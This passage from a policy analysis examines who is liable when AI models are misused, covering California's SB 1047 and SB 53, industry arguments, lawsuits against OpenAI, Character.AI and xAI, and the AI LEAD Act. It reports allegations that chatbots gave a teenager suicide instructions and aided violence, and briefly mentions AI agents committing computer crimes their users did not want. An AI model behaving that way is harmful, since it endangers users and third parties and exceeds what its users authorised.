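| Developer's certification | Sent to a new Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury | Sent to the attorney general, with no perjury clause |
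| New regulator | Frontier Model Division, under a board | No division, but a board and an existing state agency would update the thresholds, and the agency would set rules for auditors |
| Fine-tuning that created a new covered model | At least 3×10²⁵ operations | The same, and a cost of more than $10 million |

The bill's June standard, "reasonable assurance," concerned the result of a developer's work, while the final standard, "reasonable care," concerned the work itself. A developer that tested a model thoroughly and still missed a danger might have failed the June standard but would have had a good defense under the final one. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) pointed out that even the earlier text expressly said it didn't demand certainty, although investors at a16z were telling the public that developers would have to certify that their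 models could not cause harm.

Wiener said the August amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Most of the trade groups disagreed and kept opposing the bill.

### The trade groups

On May 8, the software trade association SIIA, CalChamber, TechNet and seven other groups made the clearest statement of the misuser argument in a joint letter (SIIA, 2024). "Ultimately, liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm," they wrote. They objected to liability "automatically defaulting to the developer", who they argued could not foresee or block every harmful use. According to Lovely, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple all belonged to TechNet. Membership doesn't show that a company agreed with everything in the letter,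 and Anthropic's own letters contradict it.

The coalition repeated the argument after the August amendments. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* told Assembly members that the bill would hold developers liable for any harm from a model built on theirs, "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties". On September 6, CalChamber (2024) asked for a veto and compared the bill to a law that would make engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever misuse their engines, and hold them automatically liable if someone did. CalChamber said the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability".

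The bill's final text doesn't support that description. It required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and a developer that took such care and followed the other rules would have owed nothing. The engine in CalChamber's comparison had no defect, but the bill would have penalized developers only for their own violations.

The coalition was right, though, that a developer's duties extended to models that other people had altered. It gave the example of someone fine-tuning a model on data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer had left out. If that person used enough computing power to cross the bill's threshold, they would have become the developer of a new model. If they spent only a few thousand dollars, the original developer would have had to show it had taken reasonable care to consider this kind of alteration before release. The original developer would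 have had a good defense if careful tests had given no sign that cheap fine-tuning could make the model dangerous.

CalChamber also raised a better objection, asking whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not completely rule out a catastrophe caused by someone else. The bill prohibited only unreasonable risk, but it gave no figure for an acceptable chance of mass casualties. Developers would have had to guess, and a court might later have disagreed.

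Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that cosponsored the bill, thought the industry was simply reacting to rules that most manufacturers already follow. "Liability is alien to tech," Gandhi said in Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

In late August, NetChoice (2024), an association of internet companies, and seven other groups asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that no amendment could fix its basic flaw, that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted legislation that held bad actors directly responsible. They also quoted eight members of Congress from California, who argued that it was unfair to expect any developer to have full control over its users.

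NetChoice was right that the bill regulated development, starting before a model was trained. But the bill left every criminal law against terrorism and hacking in force, so it didn't regulate development "instead of" punishing misuse. Nor did it require developers to have complete control over users.

NetChoice also argued that the harms were "entirely theoretical" and that nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. That was a reasonable point against acting in 2024, although a law meant to prevent catastrophes would be of little use if it could be passed only after one. NetChoice also cited research which concluded that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. This has little bearing on misuse, since a person who wants to build a weapon can supply the intention and much of the skill.

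SIIA (2024) wrote to Newsom again on August 30, this time with the Consumer Technology Association. The two groups complained that the bill placed the onus on "well-intentioned developers — not bad actors themselves". Their main objection was that nobody yet knew how to measure the risk of people misusing a frontier model, so the threat of lawsuits could not make developers build safer models when they had no way to check how safe a model was.

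This objection was partly right. No official standard existed, and the state agency that would set rules for auditors had not written them. The two groups also claimed that the bill would force developers to anticipate "every way that their models could be misused", but the final text required only reasonable care against critical harms. It also required developers to consider federal guidance and industry best practice, so the standard could have developed along with the science.

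### Andreessen Horowitz and the startups

Wiener had accused Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) of spreading inaccurate claims about the bill. The firm replied on August 2, about two weeks before the main amendments, with a long letter raising several objections (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The letter briefly made the misuser argument, noting that federal law already criminalizes bioweapons, weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks, and that legislators should penalize "bad conduct" and leave the technology alone. It also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening trade between states.

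The firm's most detailed complaint was that SB 1047 created new civil liability, which Wiener had denied. The firm argued that software developers currently face little tort liability because contracts usually govern the use of software, and where they do, California courts bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. The bill would add a long list of duties, along with penalties that only the state could seek.

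Andreessen Horowitz was right about the duties and penalties, and the final text kept most of them. The firm's account of existing law was less relevant, because the rule about financial loss would not stop victims of a biological attack from suing. They would have suffered physical injury, and most would have had no contract with the developer.

Other parts of the letter went out of date within weeks. The firm objected that executives would have to swear to uncertain predictions under penalty of perjury, and Wiener removed that provision. It also objected that the fine-tuning threshold ignored cost, and Wiener added the $10 million minimum. The firm's claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law was already wrong when the firm made it, because the June text limited the developer's duties to people who trained or fine-tuned a model with a great deal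 of computing power.

The startup incubator Y Combinator organized a letter in which more than 130 startup founders made a more alarming version of the misuser argument. They warned that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Local News Matters traced this claim to the bill's perjury clause, which would have made it a crime for a developer to lie to the state about its model's design or tests. The bill never made it a crime to fail to predict misuse, and it no longer had a perjury clause after August.

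### Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

**Meta.** Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote to Wiener in June. He argued that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they aren't equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). He warned that this liability for misuse would discourage open-weight release, which Meta did more than its main American competitors. He also complained that the bill required companies "to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

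Wiener correctly answered that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", and he had amended it so that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control. But Meta's complaint was still stronger than most after the amendments. If releasing a model's weights posed an unreasonable risk because strangers could remove its safeguards, the developer's only lawful choice would have been to keep the weights private. Whether that counts against the bill depends on how dangerous the model is.

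On August 8, Firefox maker Mozilla wrote jointly with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, both of which support open models (Mozilla, 2024). They called the safe development and deployment of AI "a shared responsibility" and wanted lawmakers to divide it proportionately. They did not ask that only people who misuse models be held responsible.

Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as quoted by Local News Matters. This business prediction could apply to almost any strict rule, but Newsday reported that Google, like Meta, also thought regulation should focus on people who exploit AI systems to do harm. The final text required audits, tests and yearly statements, which gives some support to a complaint about cost. There is less support for the prediction that companies would leave, because,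 as Lovely noted, the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they had their offices.

Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, which Local News Matters grouped with letters from the bill's opponents. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law. Neither article describes Microsoft objecting to liability for misuse, so they don't clearly show that it used the argument.

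OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August 21 letter to Wiener, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security. He also argued that state laws would produce a "patchwork" and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He supported the goal of developing and deploying frontier models safely.

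Kwon did not argue in the letter that misusers should pay instead of developers. He cited the same letter from members of Congress that NetChoice had quoted on control over users, but for its warnings about innovation. OpenAI's objection therefore applied equally to every part of the bill, including the rules unrelated to liability. The amendments could not have resolved this objection, because any California law would be a state law.

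Wiener replied the same day. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That was fair, because Kwon named the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the new board only to argue that the federal government should do such work. Wiener also pointed to the bill's support from national security figures, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Defense Department's AI center, according to a copy of the press release kept by Longterm Wiki. Wiener had told startup founders that he had no confidence that the federal government would act.

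### Anthropic and Elon Musk

Anthropic also opposed the bill as then written, but for a very different reason. In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected above all to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state could penalize a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic said that applying its own safety policy to a product for the first time had exposed many ambiguities, and that regulators without such experience might require the wrong precautions. It said it would support SB 1047 if the legislature made a list of changes.

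It proposed to rely on deterrence. Each large developer would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what to put in it. The state could act before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish or implement its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a plan that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, the developer should "share liability, even if the catastrophe was partly precipitated by a downstream actor".

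Anthropic rejected the idea that only the person who misuses a model should be liable. It argued that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent this. But developers can in principle train an AI system to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

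The proposal would also have weakened the bill by abolishing the Frontier Model Division and leaving the state little power to act on a bad safety plan until people had died or the danger was imminent. Lovely reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. A researcher at a top AI company told Lovely that safety colleagues there seemed broadly to support SB 1047 and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter".

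Wiener's August amendments gave Anthropic about half of what it wanted. On August 21, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that the company was not certain. Amodei listed the liability provisions among the benefits. They made clear that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse and tied that responsibility to the quality of a company's safety plan, which would give every developer a reason to write a good one.

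Amodei still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that auditors might end up enforcing vague standards. Both concerns had a basis in the bill's final text. He thought the burdens would probably be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training frontier models, wrote on X on August 26 that California should probably pass the bill, though he described it as "a tough call." He compared regulating AI to regulating any other product that could endanger the public. The post didn't discuss who should pay for misuse, but it showed that the head of a company likely to fall under the bill was willing to accept it, including its duties toward third parties.

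### Newsom's veto

Newsom's veto message of September 29 did not include liability for misuse among the reasons for the veto. Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The governor also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules that drew on more evidence about what AI systems can do.

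Some of Newsom's message resembles the industry's letters. CalChamber had complained on September 6 that the bill covered models based on computing power and cost, and so would miss dangerous models that were cheap to train. Newsom's concern with high-risk settings also resembles the view that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than its development. But someone can hold that view without thinking that only the misuser should be liable. Newsom called for severe consequences for "bad actors" without explaining whether he meant criminals, careless developers or both.

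Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. That position seems inconsistent with Anthropic's July proposal, which would have delayed most enforcement until after a catastrophe. The industry's arguments about misuse may have influenced Newsom in private, but his stated reasons for the veto would apply equally to a bill with no liability provisions.

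### SB 53, the law that California passed instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy on frontier models. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it took "a very light-touch approach".

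SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new frontier model they release. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition still includes misuse, such as a model giving expert help to someone making a biological weapon. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

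Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no general duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse, and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish its framework, violates it or makes misleading statements about it, but the law doesn't provide for damages when someone uses a model to cause a catastrophe. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. The legislature also dropped a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030.

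Anthropic supported SB 53, as did labor unions, AI safety groups and other civil society organizations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

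SB 53 requires developers to write and publish their own safety plans and penalizes dishonesty, closely following part of what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. It omits what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, that a developer should share liability if its weak plan contributed to a catastrophe. Amodei had warned Newsom in August 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. SB 53 is somewhat stricter than that because the state can penalize a company for breaking its own plan, but a company can still comply by writing a weak plan and following it.

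## What do developers argue when they are sued?

Because SB 53 created no right to damages, people who blame an AI model for their injuries still have to sue under older law. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counted more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies before more were filed on September 2, 2026. They concern suicides, mass shootings and other harm involving people who used chatbots. The companies have mostly argued that the user broke the rules, that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, that its output is free speech, or that the company could not have known what a user was planning. Commentators had often assumed that these cases would depend on Section 230 instead.

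### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" party. If a Facebook user falsely posts that a local dentist sells stolen drugs, the dentist can sue the user for defamation. But a claim against Facebook would fail, because Facebook is an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher of the post, and someone else wrote the post.

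Now suppose a patient asks a chatbot about the dentist and the model makes up the same accusation. The developer still runs an online service, and the dentist would still be suing it as a publisher, but nobody else wrote the accusation. The statute protects a service only if it was not responsible "in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content (quoted in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026). A company whose model wrote the accusation will have trouble meeting that condition. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it would not protect the company behind a chatbot.

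Developers could argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote in its training data. A Daily Journal commentary argues that this defense should fail if the false claim appeared nowhere before the chatbot produced it. It cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have met before, and can still commit libel. Developers could also point to the user's prompt. Reason reports that law professor Eric Goldman has suggested courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". It is unclear, according to Reason, how Section 230 would then apply, but the statute's words "in part" count against the developer. The defense looks stronger when a chatbot merely quotes someone else's web page.

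Public officials and one leading developer expressed similar doubts about Section 230 in 2023. In February the Supreme Court heard argument in Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendations. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI that writes poetry or polemics does more than select or digest other people's content, and that Section 230 would not protect such output. The Court decided the case without interpreting the statute, so the remark has no legal force. In May a Senate committee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the law covered the company's product. "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," Altman replied, as quoted by Semafor. He also told Senator Josh Hawley that he thought people could sue AI companies under existing law. The next month Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection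 in claims involving generative AI, but Congress did not pass it.

At least one developer has since pleaded Section 230 over AI-generated material. Meta invoked it in two California suits about scam advertisements, Forrest v. Meta (2024) and Bouck v. Meta (2026). The plaintiffs argued that Meta's own AI tools had helped to make the advertisements. In Bouck, the court accepted that text or images could be Meta's creation if they came from Meta's tools with only "inspiration from the scammers". Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, call that conclusion unprecedented. The court did not find Meta liable, and left the factual question of how much Meta had contributed for later in the case.

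In November 2025, OpenAI reportedly also listed Section 230 among its defenses in Raine v. OpenAI, a suit over a teenager's suicide. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony, but a defense listed in a court filing is weak evidence of what a company thinks the law should be. Defendants usually list every defense they might want, because they can lose the right to raise one that they leave out. Accounts conflict on whether the chatbot company Character.AI invoked Section 230 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, the Florida case described earlier. Semafor reported that its lawyers had, while the website AI Standard of Care says they had not. The judge did not rule on Section 230.

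In Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform did not lose its Section 230 immunity by using generative AI to moderate users' posts. Whether Section 230 covers text that a model composes was still an open question in August 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). Plaintiffs often avoid that question by suing over how a company designed its chatbot instead of what the chatbot said. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found courts willing to consider such claims without discussing Section 230.

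Even a developer with a good Section 230 defense may now get less from it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the statute provides a defense against liability, not immunity from lawsuits. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who strongly supports the statute, objects that the law's main benefit was ending bad cases before they became expensive.

### Blaming the user: Raine v. OpenAI

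Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. They allege that ChatGPT told their son his thoughts were valid, gave him information about methods of suicide, and eventually gave him specific instructions.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death tragic but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI as attributing the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI said its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family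 of Adam Raine* (2025).

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

In the SB 1047 debate, the trade groups used "misuse" for cases where a user set out to hurt other people, but Raine harmed only himself. A company that prohibits using its chatbot for self-harm has also plainly foreseen that someone might do so, which weakens the defense.

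The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they show how the product behaved. A jury could take them as proof that the safeguards worked and Raine ignored them. It could also conclude that the system had repeatedly detected the danger, and that a careful company would have designed it to end the conversation or alert someone.

Many similar suits have followed. San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman is handling 33 of them together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If Schulman agrees, the families will lose their product liability claims and have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Their cases would be harder to win but would not end, since most of the families have also claimed negligence. The question was still in dispute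 as of December 1, 2026. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would settle it by applying product liability standards to AI systems.

### Warnings about false answers

OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzling money from a nonprofit. OpenAI argued that the user who had prompted the answer knew it was false, and that its terms warned users that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). The court at first refused to dismiss the case, but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that, given the warnings, no reasonable person would have taken the answer as fact. It also found that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce such errors showed that the company had not been negligent.

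This second finding supports the idea that ordinary negligence law can protect a careful developer, but other defendants can't count on the same result. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to end Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over allegedly false statements by its AI. Warnings also help only with some kinds of harm. A note that ChatGPT makes mistakes may stop a reader from believing a false statement about Walters, but it doesn't protect a hospital from a hacker who gets correct instructions from the model for breaking into its network.

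### Free speech: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI relied on free speech as its main defense in Garcia, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. When the company asked the court to dismiss the suit in January 2025, it argued first that the First Amendment bars people from suing media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech, according to a George Mason University summary (2026). It also denied that its chatbot was a product. If courts fully accepted the free speech argument, it would protect developers more broadly than the misuser argument does, because it would apply whether or not anyone had misused the model.

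Judge Anne Conway rejected the defendants' free speech argument but left room for them to raise it again with more evidence. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as quoted by the Daily Journal, and that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also let the product liability claims proceed. Because the case settled, no higher court will review either decision.

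Conway also kept Google in the case, which may matter more to companies that supply models to others. Garcia's lawyers argued that Google had provided a component of the chatbot and helped Character.AI do wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) explains that Google had supplied cloud computing and specialized chips that the chatbot needed, which went beyond ordinary business services. Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). If other courts follow Conway, a developer could have to defend a deployer's chatbot even though it never dealt with the user.

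### When a user hurts other people

Most suits against AI companies concern harm to the chatbot's user, so they reveal little about how courts would treat a developer whose model helped a criminal. In a smaller group, the user attacked someone else, so those suits are closer to the disputes over SB 1047.

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and the widow of one of them sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint says that the alleged gunman, who has pleaded not guilty, had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when a user seems to be planning an attack, according to PBS. OpenAI has said that it could not have known the gunman's plans. It also told the court that it had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360. The widow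 replied in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defense.

OpenAI's argument that it could not have foreseen the harm is strongest if each message looked innocent on its own. Thousands of students might ask when a building is busy, for example. The argument is weaker if the same account also discussed guns and killing, so the full chat record is the most important evidence in the case.

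OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of the person who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months before the February 2026 attack. The company told CBS News that it had considered alerting the police but concluded that the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm. Altman later apologized for not reporting the account. Victims' families filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). The plaintiffs allege that several employees recommended contacting the police and that the company refused in order to protect its reputation.

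OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had no sign of danger from an account it had banned. Its lawyers can still argue that the sign was too weak to act on, or that the company had no legal duty to report it. American law doesn't usually require people to warn others about a stranger's plans, but it makes exceptions for some relationships, such as a therapist's with a patient. No court has decided whether a chatbot company's relationship with its users is close enough to qualify.

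In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI has first asked the court to send the cases to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports the company's argument that most of the evidence is there, including the police officers, school officials and mental health providers involved. If the cases move, American courts may never rule on what OpenAI owed the victims. The list of witnesses suggests that OpenAI may later argue that Canadian institutions missed their own chances to stop the attack.

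In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and both estates have sued. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the son's case because the mother's was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI was at fault. He observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew, and that the risk of the son hurting himself may differ from the risk of him hurting his mother, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. By that reasoning, a developer that knew its chatbot could worsen a user's despair might still be able to argue that it didn't foresee a murder.

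In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said that it first learned of the situation the day before she sued, and suspended the account that day. Her lawyer said that the company had refused to act for months. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account closed and hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong. A court couldn't give a similar order to the developer of an open-weight model that a stalker had already downloaded.

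### xAI sues a user

In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using its Grok chatbot to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, calls it the first case of its kind and notes that xAI was facing other suits in which plaintiffs argued that the company itself was responsible. One was the St. Clair case over sexualized fake images.

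Tort law can hold both a user and a developer responsible for the same harm, so winning against the user would not prove that xAI's safeguards were adequate. But a win could help xAI persuade a jury to assign most of the blame to users, if someone can identify them.

No court has yet ruled on who is liable for Grok's images. A New York judge has ordered St. Clair's suit transferred to Texas and in July declined to delay the move, according to *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). A group of women has brought a separate class action in California. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge there refused to pause their case or send it to Texas.

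### Suits by state attorneys general

States have also sued OpenAI, mainly over what it told its customers. Florida's Attorney General sued first, on June 1, 2026, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state accuses OpenAI and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, while failing to warn users of its dangers. It also alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters, and it had already opened a criminal investigation into the university shooting in April.

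Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long passages of text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety without good grounds. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, help with violence, and failures to discourage suicide as examples of harm. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

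The argument that the misuser is responsible is a weak answer to the charge of deception. If a company tells parents that a product is safe for their children, knowing that it isn't, the company itself has made a false statement, whatever a criminal later does with the product. OpenAI will have to defend its own claims and the evidence behind them. The argument is more relevant to the passages about mass shootings, since the gunmen chose to kill.

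It has no bearing on another part of the October suits, about AI agents that commit computer crimes their users did not want. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. All nine cases are at an early stage in state courts, which may rule differently on the same facts.

### How contracts move the risk

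Developers also use contracts with users and business customers to limit their risk before anyone sues. Usage policies list what users may not do with a model. A developer can close the account of someone who breaks these policies, and it can cite the policies in court, as OpenAI did against the Raine family. But a policy only helps if it binds the user. Goldman told KQED, for a story on xAI's attempt to move a Grok suit to Texas, that courts are "inconsistent" about whether updated terms bind users. The answer often depends on how the company's website presented the terms.

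Liability caps limit how much a customer can recover. Under OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms, a user could claim no more than the greater of $100 or what they had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI cited the limits on its liability in the Raine case. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits when gross carelessness has injured someone, and a cap can't normally bind a person who never agreed to it. The hospital in the earlier example had no contract with the developer, so a cap wouldn't affect its claim even if the attacker had accepted the developer's terms.

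A business contract can determine who ultimately pays for a lawsuit through an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover the other's legal losses. The lawyer Lena Kempe, writing for Bloomberg Government, advises AI companies to require this promise from clients for lawsuits that arise from changing a model or using it for high-risk purposes.

Suppose the software firm that owned the coding assistant had signed such a clause, and a court then ordered the developer to pay the hospital $1 million. The developer would still owe the hospital the full amount, but could demand it back from the software firm. If the firm had only $200,000, the developer would lose the other $800,000. An indemnity from a small deployer is therefore worth little in a disaster, but it may still make the deployer pay for a weakness that only the developer could have fixed.

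Some developers have voluntarily taken on copyright risk. In late 2023, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend paying business customers sued by copyright owners over a model's output, and to cover what those customers had to pay. Businesses had worried about such suits, so the promises helped sell the models. The promises typically excluded customers who switched off safety filters or knew they were copying someone's work.

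These indemnities show that a developer can accept financial responsibility for some of what its customers do with a model while excluding deliberate wrongdoing. But a company can estimate the cost of copyright claims more easily than the cost of a cyberattack. It also chooses which customers to protect, and it can raise its prices to pay for the promise. The victims of a cyberattack have usually bought nothing from the developer, so promising to pay them would not win it any sales.

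## How have developers answered bills for product liability and strict liability?

Developers have mostly not responded to these bills in public. From September 2025 to December 2026, members of Congress and one advocacy group put forward at least eight proposals that would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. One small AI company endorsed the first. OpenAI said it wanted to work with Congress on safety legislation but took no position on any particular bill. No known statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or a major trade group addresses the 2026 proposals.

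A company that hasn't commented publicly on a proposal doesn't necessarily oppose it. Several of the proposals are unfinished drafts, and companies often lobby in private. But the published texts of three proposals deal directly with misuse, so readers can check how far the developers' earlier arguments apply to them.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, after parents told a Senate hearing that chatbots had harmed their children. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, in which case the parents can sue the maker, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

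Under the U.S. Senate's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, the bill's full name, a victim could win by proving that any one of these caused the harm:

- the developer designed the system carelessly;
- the developer carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- the system didn't live up to an express promise that the developer had made about it;
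- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

The last ground is strict liability, but only for defective products.

The words "or misused" are incompatible with the view that only the misuser should pay. If a developer could reasonably foresee that people would use its coding model to break into networks, the misuse would not by itself defeat the hospital's claim in the earlier example. The hospital could also claim its lost income, because the bill counts financial injury as harm. It would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the closure, so the developer could argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause.

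The bill also contains a protection similar to one that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had recommended in its liability guide. A victim who alleges a careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable."

The attacker would be liable too, because the bill treats a deployer who intentionally misuses an AI system as if he had developed it. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates such a system, even for personal purposes. A court would have to dismiss the software firm that owned the coding assistant from the case if the firm had neither misused nor substantially modified the model, as long as the developer was present and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the firm might have to pay instead. An American company that builds on a foreign open-weight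 model would therefore take on a risk that it could otherwise leave to the developer.

The bill is less clear about how to divide damages when more than one party is at fault. It makes each party "jointly and severally liable", but only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which sounds more like several liability. If the attacker can't pay, how much the hospital recovers depends on how a court reads this wording.

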